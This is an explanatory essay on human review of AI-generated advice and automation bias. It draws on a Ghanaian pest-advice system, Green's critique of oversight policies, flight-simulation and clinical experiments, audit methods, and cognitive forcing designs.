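Pezego, the Ghanaian system that Li and colleagues describe, advises farmers on pests and crop diseases. A farmer reports a problem through a phone app, and the software uses the report to query a database of registered pesticides. An LLM drafts advice from the results. A second check compares the draft with the database and sends it back for a rewrite if the draft breaks a rule. An extension officer, a government adviser who supports farmers in a district, can then approve or edit the draft.

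The software also stores advice that officers have approved so that it can use it again. A new report must match the stored case on crop, pest and category of growth stage. If it does, the software calculates a score:

similarity = 0.6 × match in location + 0.4 × match in the description of the damage

The system reuses the stored advice if the score is at least 0.83. Location is weighted so heavily that two reports from the same place, with a location match of 1, reach that score with a description match of only about 0.58.

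Li and colleagues compared the full system with simpler ones on 1,240 simulated pest reports. A larger LLM judged whether each answer obeyed all the rules.

| System | Share of answers that broke no rule |
|---|---|
| LLM alone | 0.62 |
| LLM with retrieved passages of text | 0.71 |
| LLM with database queries | 0.83 |
| LLM with checking and rewriting | 0.89 |
| Full Pezego system, with stored cases | 0.94 |

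The database brought the largest single gain. A smaller, openly available model improved even more, from 0.44 alone to 0.86 in the full system. At a score of 0.94, about 74 of the 1,240 answers still broke at least one rule, and officers would have to catch those as well as any bad advice that broke no rules. No officer took part in this test, so it did not measure how many they would catch.

The evidence on the officers comes from 135 reports they reviewed during training sessions. They left 102 unchanged and edited another 14 without altering the farming advice. They corrected the advice in the other 19, most often the choice of pesticide or the dose. For instance, they added brand names sold in local shops or stated how many milliliters to put in a knapsack sprayer. Some also added safety warnings or explained how to scout a field for pests. Supporters of review expect experts to supply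 local details like these.

Li and colleagues treat the officers' decisions as the correct answers, and so conclude that the advice was right in 116 of the 135 cases, or 86%. This assumption makes it impossible to detect overreliance among the officers. If an officer approved the wrong pesticide, the report counted as a success for the system. If the officers had approved all 135 recommendations without reading them, the system would have scored 100%. Only the 19 recommendations that officers corrected counted as wrong, so the officers' acceptance rate for wrong advice was zero by definition.

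Li and colleagues also used the same decisions to test the LLM judge. It flagged 16 of the 19 reports that officers had corrected and 2 of the 116 they had accepted. By these counts it agreed with the officers in 130 of 135 cases, or 96%, although the paper gives its accuracy as 91.9%. They treat the two extra flags as false alarms, but these could have been errors that the officers missed. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes the same ambiguity in medicine, where light editing can mean either that the AI was accurate or that the reviewer was not paying attention. It cites a study of software that extracts hospital quality measures from records, in which nearly half the disagreements between the AI and the human reviewers were human errors.

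It is unclear whether officers review stored advice again. Li and colleagues write that the software serves a matching case immediately, skipping the drafting and checking steps, but also that officers validate all drafts before farmers receive them. This matters because 739 of the 1,240 simulated reports (60%) drew on stored advice. If officers don't review it again, one officer's mistake could reach every farmer who sends a similar report, and stored advice could continue to recommend a product that has lost its registration. Even if officers do review it, they might skim it because a colleague has already approved it.

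Li and colleagues also surveyed 30 officers and 36 farmers. Twenty-five of the officers agreed that being able to edit the AI's plan was important, and 14 agreed that they had noticed mistakes in its advice. The paper describes this as mistakes in nearly half of the cases, but the figure is the share of officers who noticed mistakes, and some of them may have noticed only one.

Twenty-four of the farmers had previously bought sprays from a local shop without advice, so Pezego may have been a large improvement for them. Thirty-four agreed that they trusted the app's report more when they knew an officer had checked it. If they act on that trust, they become more likely to treat their crops based on an error the officer missed.

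### When the reviewer defers to the system

Requiring expert review shifts part of the overreliance problem from the user to the reviewer. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that reviewers cannot do the job adequately. He examined 41 policy documents that rely on people to oversee software, such as the tools courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 stress that officials remain free to disagree with it, and seven require that human involvement be "meaningful".

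Green finds little evidence that any of these approaches works. An agency can satisfy a ban on fully automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp the output. Giving people discretion does not help much if they cannot tell good outputs from bad ones. Police in London, for instance, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrule risk scores, but typically to detain people the software recommended releasing.

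Policies that call for meaningful oversight generally say reviewers should have the authority to overrule the software, understand how it works and weigh other information. Judges already have the authority to overrule it. Explanations of how a system reached its answer can make people trust wrong answers more, and automation bias persists even after training. Green sees a basic mismatch in agencies buying software because it predicts better than their staff, then asking the same staff to find its mistakes.

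His second objection is that oversight policies make bad systems look safe and shift the blame when those systems fail. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. An extension officer who approves a bad draft could be blamed in the same way, though the officer did not choose the software or decide how many drafts to review.

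Green's critique applies only partly to farming and medicine. An agronomist can look up whether a pesticide is approved for maize, but nobody can check in advance whether a defendant will commit another crime. Green also notes an exception among the government systems, in Allegheny County, where child welfare staff overrode many of a risk score's errors. His evidence predates the spread of LLMs, whose drafts give a reviewer more to check than a score does.

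Still, experts miss many errors even when they know to look for them. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test in which Gertz and colleagues planted errors in 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less senior ones caught 80.0%. The test measured proofreading, and the reports did not come from an AI that the radiologists might have trusted. Such trust can make errors harder to catch, and wrong AI suggestions have misled even very experienced radiologists.

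The evidence on AI drafts is thinner. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports that one of the 50 AI drafts checked described a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the invented treatment, but the least experienced one left it in. A second review does not always help. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a legal filing that cited cases that did not exist. The lawyer who filed it missed the false citations, and so did the trial court, which relied on them in an order that an appeals court later threw out.

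Reviewers' workloads are part of the explanation. The 30 officers in Ghana support an average of about 1,480 farmers each. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that approving every decision turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measures how an AI reviewer's performance depends on effort. The reviewer checked drafts against a company's financial statements with a limited number of line lookups. It caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The numbers would be different for people, but a reviewer with time for only a third of the necessary checks would probably miss many errors.

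Making reviewers do more work can increase overreliance. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people evaluated AI suggestions. Requiring them to correct flagged errors made them less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. One explanation is that they could avoid the extra work by approving the suggestion. Pezego's officers face a similar choice between approving a draft and editing it.

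AI can also create unnecessary work. According to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), a New York health system generated draft replies to every patient message, including the 80% that received no response. Clinicians with too many drafts to read have to decide which ones to skim. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of clinicians who use generative AI, found that respondents reported checking 70% of the drafted content on average, and that those who trusted the tools more checked less. Some of them may sensibly have focused on the riskiest passages, but the survey could not distinguish this from complacency.

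The order of the steps also matters. An expert who reads the AI's draft first starts from its diagnosis and product choice, and has to find a reason to depart from them. Green cites experiments in which people worked better with software if they made a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. With Pezego, the officer starts with a finished draft instead.

### Checking the reviewers

Supporters of review can accept most of this criticism and still argue for testing reviewers instead of giving up on them. Green himself does not want to remove people from decisions. He proposes that agencies first show in experiments, ultimately with the staff who will do the job, that people can catch the software's errors. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the system, and the agency would keep monitoring how staff use it.

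Such testing seems to be uncommon. *From authoring to editing* points out that studies of AI-written clinical notes have mostly measured time and workload, and that the published evidence does not establish whether doctors actually review the notes or do it well. An organization can test for both in several ways.

In an **independent second reading**, another expert works through the same problem without seeing the AI's draft or the first reviewer's decision, and someone compares the results. This is expensive, but it can reveal omissions that reading the draft cannot. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) gives an example from law. A lawyer can look up a cited case to see whether it exists, but nothing in the draft points to an important case that the AI left out, so the lawyer can find it only by doing the research again.

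A second reader also helps because people miss different things. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of errors will get past both. In practice the misses overlap, because some errors are hard for everyone and because two people who read the same persuasive draft may fall for the same mistake. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, found that AI reviewers' misses partly overlap. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that none of them caught were all places where he had deleted information from a paper.

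Some reviewers redo the work without being asked. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which participants oversaw an AI that graded students' tests. Most began by grading the tests themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. This protects their independence, but it leaves little reason to have the AI grade. An organization can limit the extra work by requiring second readings only for a random sample of cases and for those where a mistake would do the most harm.

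**Planted errors.** A supervisor puts wrong advice among the drafts a reviewer has to check, and removes it afterward if the reviewer approves it. As in an experiment, the share that the reviewer approves measures overreliance. It also gives a rough estimate of the real errors that got through:

total real errors ≈ real errors caught ÷ share of planted errors caught

Suppose the officers in Ghana had caught 80% of planted errors, like the less senior radiologists. The 19 reports they corrected would then be 80% of about 24 faulty ones, so about five of the 116 they accepted would have been wrong. The actual number could be higher or lower, because nobody has measured the officers' catch rate.

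The estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones, and Litvak acknowledges he does not know how closely his planted errors resemble those in published papers. Supervisors would do better to plant errors rarely, so that reviewers are no more alert than usual, and to base them on mistakes the system has made. The feed-wheat proposal would be a good candidate because it broke no rule.

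An auditor can find the errors that reviewers approved only by sampling the advice they left unchanged. Radiology departments have done similar audits of reports written by people. For *RadCLARE*, two radiologists reread reports that colleagues had finalized and found 506 errors in 1,000 reports. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, researchers found 117 errors in 800 consecutive reports, most commonly omissions. The rates may differ so much partly because the teams defined errors differently.

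An audit of approved AI advice could work the same way, but a small one can be falsely reassuring. If an auditor examines 30 approved recommendations at random and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%. Even if an audit of all 116 reports that the Ghanaian officers accepted found no errors, the rate in similar future cases could be as high as about 2.6%.

Auditors can be wrong too, so a third expert should settle disagreements. Auditors can also defer to the person whose work they are checking. To prevent this, an auditor can answer the farmer's question before seeing the recommendation, and judge a mix of approved and rejected drafts without knowing which were approved.

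## The view that reliable systems make people check less

Checking a recommendation takes time that extension officers, pharmacists and auditors need for other work. Psychologists who study automation argue that people divide limited attention among their tasks and take it first from whatever seems to run well without them. On this view, a system that is nearly always right gets little checking, and its users are poorly prepared for its rare errors. People who hold this view still want accurate systems, but they expect the drop in checking to cancel part of the gain from better advice.

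### Where attention goes

Researchers at first studied complacency and automation bias separately. They looked for complacency in people who supervise running equipment, such as pilots on autopilot, and for automation bias in people who receive advice. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed both bodies of research and explained them with a single model built around attention. In outline, it works like this:

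1. A person comes to a system with some readiness to leave it unchecked. This depends on the person's attitude to technology and on how reliable and consistent the system has been.
2. When other tasks press, the person looks less often at the information behind the system's output, such as a gauge, a patient's chart or a pesticide label.
3. As long as the system is right, this does no harm and saves time, so the readiness grows.
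4. When the system is wrong, the person has not seen the information that would have revealed it, and misses the problem or follows the bad advice. If the person then notices the failure, the readiness falls again.

People pay more attention again after they notice an error, but they pay less after one they miss, because it looks like a success. Wu's case fits the model well, although the good advice that won him over was about timing and fertilizer, which had little to do with whether a herbicide was safe for sesame.

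The second step depends on workload. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency when manual tasks competed with the automated one for a person's attention. Parasuraman and Riley also say that workload affects how well people monitor automation, as do the automation's reliability and consistency. They add that people differ so much that it is hard to predict how any one person will use automation.

The effort of checking matters too, but researchers disagree about how much. Jovchevski and colleagues describe two explanations of automation bias: people follow advice to save the effort of looking for evidence, or they trust the machine too much, believing its answers are better than their own. Each explanation may hold under different conditions. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and her collaborators found that a belief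 in the superiority of computers strongly predicted compliance when the contrary evidence was easy to see. When evidence was harder to get, attention and effort mattered far more. Evidence is hard to get for a farmer who would have to telephone an agronomist. It is easy to see for an extension officer with the pesticide database open on the same screen, so making the database easier to read might not help the officer much.

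Holding people accountable should make checking seem more worth the effort. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested this in a 1998 study of airline pilots, which is the source of the usual definition of automation bias. Telling pilots they would have to answer for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. But conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to double-check, so this is weak evidence that an employer could get the same benefit by producing that feeling. The pilots also tended to remember cues that had never appeared, so auditors have reason not to rely on reviewers' own accounts of what they checked.

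### Steady and changing reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran the first experiment to measure the effects of complacency, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. The routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, for some participants, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

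After about 20 minutes, people using the steady routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using the changeable one. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. Both results fit the attention account. People seem to stop watching a predictable system when they have other work to do.

However, the experiment compared steady reliability with changing reliability, and the steady group included people whose automated routine was always unreliable. The result therefore does not show that people check a system less because it is more accurate. Later research on alarms has found a similar trade-off as reliability rises, but the original experiment is better evidence about the effect of consistency.

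The condition about competing tasks also does not always hold. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in people with only one task, such as reading scans for cancer or interpreting electrocardiograms. Interpreting an electrocardiogram takes more effort than glancing at a gauge, which may be why having a single task protected people from automation bias when they watched gauges but not when they did this medical work. Overreliance on an LLM is more like the medical cases, since checking an answer can take as long as finding one.

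### Omission and commission errors in a simulated flight

Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment that matches the one she published with Mosier and Burdick in 1999. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

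The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right. They could have caught every failure by looking at another part of the screen.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
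| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its six wrong instructions on average. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Students with the aid dealt correctly with about 94% of events when it was right and 47% when it was wrong. It was right often enough that they still did better overall than students without it, by five events in 100.

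Some of the details fit poorly with the attention account. If students had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, their steering should have improved, but it did not differ significantly between the groups. The students with the aid also reported as much effort as the others. They estimated on average that the aid was correct 82% of the time, when it was actually correct 94% of the time. Yet they followed most of its wrong instructions, even though checking took only a glance.

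This is compatible with the view if people check less for convenience as well as because a system has a good reputation. Students who agreed that the aid let them hand over responsibility followed more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66), as did those who thought it made them more accurate (0.59). Those who gave higher estimates of how often it was wrong followed fewer. Expecting more mistakes may have led students to check more, but checking more would also have led them to catch more mistakes and raise their estimates.

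A far more serious case shows that people can defer to a system with a bad record. During the Iraq War in 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Jovchevski and colleagues report that investigators found the operators had acted on the system's classification of the planes as threats, even though they had seen that the system was unreliable. Reliability may encourage people to check less, but they evidently also do so for other reasons.

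### What training and a second person add

Skitka's next experiment tested some obvious remedies on 144 students, who worked in crews of one or two. One third learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, and another third learned that they had to. The remaining third also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

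The students followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions on average, so the main result held up with new participants. Those taught about the errors followed 2.59, compared with 3.84 for those given the ordinary training and 3.31 for those ordered to verify. The word on the screen had no significant effect, and none of the remedies reduced omission errors. This is weak support for the reminder Wu asked for, since students who saw one every time still followed about half of the wrong instructions.

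The pairs did no better than people working alone, which also casts doubt on the idea that having a colleague look on will eliminate a reviewer's mistakes. However, the co-pilots had to solve 75 multiplication problems while they monitored the screen, and both students watched the same aid. The experiment did not test a second reader who works through the case without seeing the advice.

### What happens when people see the system fail

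If people check a system less when it has a clean record, seeing it fail should make them check more. Researchers in Berlin tested this with a simulation in which participants supervised an automated life support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised the alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could open displays to check the diagnosis, so the experimenters could record what each person looked at.

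In one experiment with 24 people, those who experienced rare failures of the aid during training later checked significantly more of the relevant information than the others, though the training did not completely remove complacency. The people who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to be those who checked least, but not everyone who checked too little followed it. *Check the box!*, a study of AI tools that screen job applicants, also found that how intensively people checked affected the quality of their decisions.

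Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey then tested a different kind of failure in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. Another 24 participants either experienced the aid missing faults during training or were only told that it might fail. Those who had experienced missed alarms watched the system more closely and made fewer omission errors, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more than before and followed wrong ones just as readily. They seem to have learned one way the aid could fail without becoming more wary of it in general. Similarly, a farmer who catches a chatbot giving the wrong dose may start checking doses but still trust its choice of product.

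In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found that experiencing an aid's failures changed people's behavior more than experiencing an aid that worked. The third and fourth steps of Parasuraman and Manzey's model may therefore not be equally strong, and an occasional visible error could offset the effect of a long run of good advice.

Counting how often people check can also miss part of the problem. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* points out that some people have opened enough information to show that the automation was wrong and followed it anyway, which is usually called looking but not seeing. Someone who counts only clicks on the supporting evidence would classify these people as careful.

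### More automation and sudden breakdowns

Related experiments varied how much of the work the automation did. A system can gather information, analyze it, choose an action or carry the action out. In medicine, examples of these stages are an alert about a symptom, a diagnosis, a recommended treatment and an infusion pump that delivers the drug. A system has a higher degree of automation when it covers more of these stages and leaves less to the person at each one.

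A meta-analysis of 18 such experiments compared systems' rankings by degree of automation with their rankings by performance, using Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved (0.51), but performance after a complete automation failure got worse (−0.34). Human-factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther.

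The decline was steepest when the system went from analyzing information to choosing an action. In the experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This result seems to come from only two experiments, though, one by Manzey and colleagues and the other from the same Berlin group.

A more basic difficulty in applying these findings to overreliance is that after a complete breakdown, people are doing the job themselves rather than following wrong advice. They may do it badly because they are out of practice or have lost track of the situation. The meta-analysis counted omission and commission errors separately, under situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is going on. Those results were less consistent, with five studies finding that awareness fell as automation increased, four finding no effect and two finding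 that it rose.

Most of the participants were students, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such findings can predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers should study people in complex settings and develop principles from those studies. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on driving as also mixed, with only some studies showing a marked increase in glances away from the road.

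### Estimates from medicine

Evidence from clinical decision support is closer to professional advice. In *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, Goddard (2012) observed that such systems tend to improve clinicians' performance, but that researchers knew relatively little about what happens when the output is wrong. In the same year, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt published a systematic review of 74 studies from several fields. They found that when the support was wrong, clinicians who had it were 26% more likely to make an incorrect decision than those without it.

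This 26% is a relative increase, not an acceptance rate. If 40% of clinicians would get a case wrong without help, about 50% would get it wrong with bad advice. If only 5% would get an easy case wrong without help, about 6% would with bad advice. The estimate also compares wrong advice with no advice, whereas testing the attention account requires comparing systems with better and worse records.

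Goddard and colleagues found that several conditions affect automation bias, including workload, task complexity and time pressure, which broadly fits an account based on scarce attention. They also listed training and an emphasis on accountability among the possible remedies. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* is more pessimistic and concludes that remedies have had little success so far. Skitka's training reduced one kind of error by a third and left the other unchanged, which could support either judgment.

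### What the account implies for filters

A domain-knowledge filter is meant to make a system more reliable. If the attention account is right, users will respond by checking less, and so become worse at catching the remaining errors. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* makes this argument about decision support in general, suggesting that more accurate systems may reduce the overall error rate but leave clinicians even less able to detect a failure when one occurs.

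Filters may have a particularly strong effect of this kind because their rules are good at catching errors that users are also fairly likely to notice, such as impossible figures and banned products. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations. Sixty are crude enough for the user to spot, and 40 are plausible. A filter removes 57 of the crude errors and three of the plausible ones. The total number of errors falls by 60%, from 100 to 40, but the number the user can spot falls by 95%, from 60 to three. A user who judges the system by the errors he notices will think it has improved much more than it has.

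In the same example, researchers could mistake the filter's effect for carelessness. Before the filter, the user followed the 40 plausible errors out of 100, so he accepted 40% of the wrong advice. Afterward, he follows 37 out of 40, or 93%. He checks exactly as carefully as before, but the filter now removes most of the errors he used to catch. To test whether filters make people careless, an experimenter has to show the same errors to people who believe the advice has been screened and to people who do not.

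Whether users can see what the filter removes may also matter. KrishokTech automatically deletes unsupported doses, so the farmer sees no sign of a problem in the answer. Showing the rejected dose would give the farmer evidence that the model makes mistakes. The Berlin experiments suggest that such evidence could keep people checking, but perhaps only for the type of mistake they have seen. In that case, farmers would check doses, which the filter already covers, but might still not check the choice of herbicide.

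The evidence for this prediction is indirect. In the classic experiments, researchers varied a system's consistency, its presence or its failures during training, but none screened its advice against rules. A filter also does not change the degree of automation, since the person still receives a recommendation and decides what to do with it. The lumberjack effect therefore applies to filters only by analogy.

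### Whether checking less is a mistake

Checking takes time, and a perfect system needs no checking. Some researchers therefore object to calling people complacent just because they missed a failure. Even a person who checks at the best possible rate will sometimes be looking elsewhere and miss one. To show complacency, an experimenter first has to work out how much checking the task warranted.

Bagheri and Jamieson tried to work out how often people should check automation in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. Their model scored each way of dividing attention and identified the best. They applied it to published data and found that people using automation with constant, high reliability did monitor inefficiently. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, while growing complacency should have made it less efficient. In this model, the best rate of checking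 was also the same however reliable the automation was. The participants may therefore have performed poorly for a reason other than growing complacency, such as still learning how to divide their attention.

For a single piece of advice, the reasoning is simpler. A check is worth making if

p × d × L > c

where p is the probability that the advice is wrong, d is the probability that the check reveals the error, L is the loss it would prevent and c is the cost of checking. Take a farmer for whom a call to an agronomist costs $10 in lost time. The call reveals 80% of errors, and each error would cost $2,000. Calling pays if the advice is wrong more often than once in 160 times.

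If the system is wrong once in 50 times, the farmer should call the agronomist every time. Over 1,000 recommendations, 20 will be wrong, the agronomist will catch 16, and the farmer will act on four. If a filter reduces the errors to one in 500, only two recommendations will be wrong. The farmer stops calling, acts on both, and is much better off. His acceptance rate for wrong advice has risen from 20% to 100%, but by this reckoning his behavior is reasonable.

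This is a good defense of checking less, but it assumes that the farmer knows how often the advice is wrong, which he can't easily learn from his own experience. Even if he has seen no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about three divided by the number of recommendations, as with an audit that finds no errors. He would need around 480 good recommendations in a row to be reasonably confident that the rate was below one in 160, and he would need to know that each one was good. Much of Wu's experience with his app was with other kinds of questions. A company that measured and published its error rate for herbicide advice would give farmers a sounder basis for deciding when to call.

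The best choice for the farmer can also differ from the best choice for everyone else. If the filter reduces errors only to one in 200, five of the 1,000 recommendations will be wrong. The farmer still gains if he stops calling, because he saves $10,000 worth of time and loses one more treatment than before, at $2,000. Wrong actions rise from four to five even though the filter has removed three quarters of the errors. The farmer in this example bears the loss himself, but when a doctor skips a check to save time, any resulting harm falls on the patient.

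## The view that the way people check should change

The rule for when a check is worth making, p × d × L > c, treats the effort of checking (c) and the chance of catching an error (d) as fixed, but designers can change both. If a farmer could see the part of a herbicide's label that lists the permitted crops, he could check the advice in seconds instead of making a phone call. If he wrote down his own choice of product first, he might be more likely to notice a strange recommendation. Designers can also mark the answers most likely to be wrong, to give the farmer an estimate of p for each answer as well as for the system overall.

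People who hold this view don't expect anyone to check everything. They want to present advice, and train its users, so that people check where the errors are. None of these methods removes wrong advice, so any benefit has to come from people accepting it less often.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who see a recommendation before deciding tend to start from it, which psychologists call anchoring. If they decide first, they can compare their answer with the recommendation, and a disagreement gives them a reason to look again. Asking for a decision first is a form of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting quick acceptance so that the user has to think. Doctors used such methods before AI, including checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis.

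Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, people had to decide before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click to see it.

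| Choosing which ingredient to remove | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | no advice given |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose correctly over all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by a quarter, but when the AI was wrong, people still did far worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that accuracy when the AI was right was roughly 67% with forcing and 72% without it. Forcing may therefore have increased underreliance, offsetting some of the benefit. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives similar support for making people wait and for making them decide first.

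Participants found the forcing designs more complex. People who liked or trusted a design more also tended to do worse when its suggestion was wrong, which is a problem for a company that chooses designs by customer satisfaction. Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, a trait that reflects how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. On the harder task of choosing both the right ingredient and the best substitute, forcing significantly helped only people who scored high on this trait.

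Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), participants had to write their own response before seeing the AI's. This did not limit the harm from the AI's errors, and people relied on the AI more when they didn't have to do this step. One possible reason is that they found the step tiring and saved effort when they could. The paper recommends using forcing only when the AI is not highly confident.

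The kind of question users have to think about also seems to matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied 214 people who used an AI for writing tasks. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's unstated assumptions, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental effort. Combining the two kinds of question seemed ineffective or even harmful. In separate interviews, however, users said the what-if questions were more helpful. For a spraying plan like Wu's, a question about assumptions might be which crops have to survive the herbicides.

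The evidence from medicine is more favorable to having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI. Both laypeople and physicians deferred to it more when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgment. The physicians deferred especially strongly when an LLM's explanation came first.

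Deciding before seeing the AI's answer need not take much longer. Koshy, Olson and colleagues ran a trial in which 70 clinicians and an AI each diagnosed the same cases, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, clinicians averaged 688 seconds per case when they went first and 631 when the AI did, a difference that was not statistically significant. But when the AI went second, it often mirrored the clinician's thinking, even though it was told to reason independently. A clinician could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. A designer who wants two independent opinions has to keep the clinician and the AI from seeing each other's diagnosis before making their own.

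Deciding first also assumes that the user can come up with an answer, which Wu could not. A milder requirement is that users approve the AI's work before continuing, but they can do this without thinking. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026), 63 people spent about 15 minutes with a tool that helps write literature reviews and stops for approval at three points. Afterward, 35% rated their trust in its summaries without further checking at 4 or 5 out of 5. This was a survey of attitudes, so some of them might still have checked in practice.

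### When explanations help

An explanation is supposed to show the user where the system's reasoning goes wrong. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. If an explanation quotes the relevant part of a herbicide's label, a farmer only has to look up that passage, but he would already need to know about herbicides to judge the claim that the mixture controls weeds while protecting the crop.

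When people cannot easily check an explanation, they may take it as a sign that the system is competent. In the skin study, LLM-written explanations raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong, the largest changes in each direction among the explanations tested. The physicians' accuracy held steady when the advice was wrong. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites this difference between the two groups as a reason to study deference as dependent on conditions rather than as an inevitable result of using AI.

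The same explanation can both help and mislead. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people estimate prices with an AI's help and showed some of them which features had influenced its answer. The explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and this perception was directly associated with abandoning a right answer for wrong advice less often. But people who saw the AI as more transparent also considered it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and these beliefs were associated with making that mistake more often. The researchers assigned the explanations at random but could not assign the beliefs, so this evidence on how explanations mislead is partly correlational.

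The format of AI advice affects even specialists' accuracy. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's advice as a plain diagnosis, as a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or as step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a plain diagnosis.

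Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot errors, but their figures for wrong advice do not clearly support this. The radiologists followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses that came with the reasoning, compared with 25% to 31% of wrong diagnoses given without it. The gain seems to have come partly from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. Radiologists also accepted slightly more of the right diagnoses when they came with reasoning.

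The list of alternatives did worse, although doctors use such lists to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. Radiologists followed the list's first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time when it was wrong. This may be because a list looks as if someone has already considered the alternatives. However, GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format, and not always in the same ones, so differences between the cases could explain part of the result.

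### Showing evidence without a verdict

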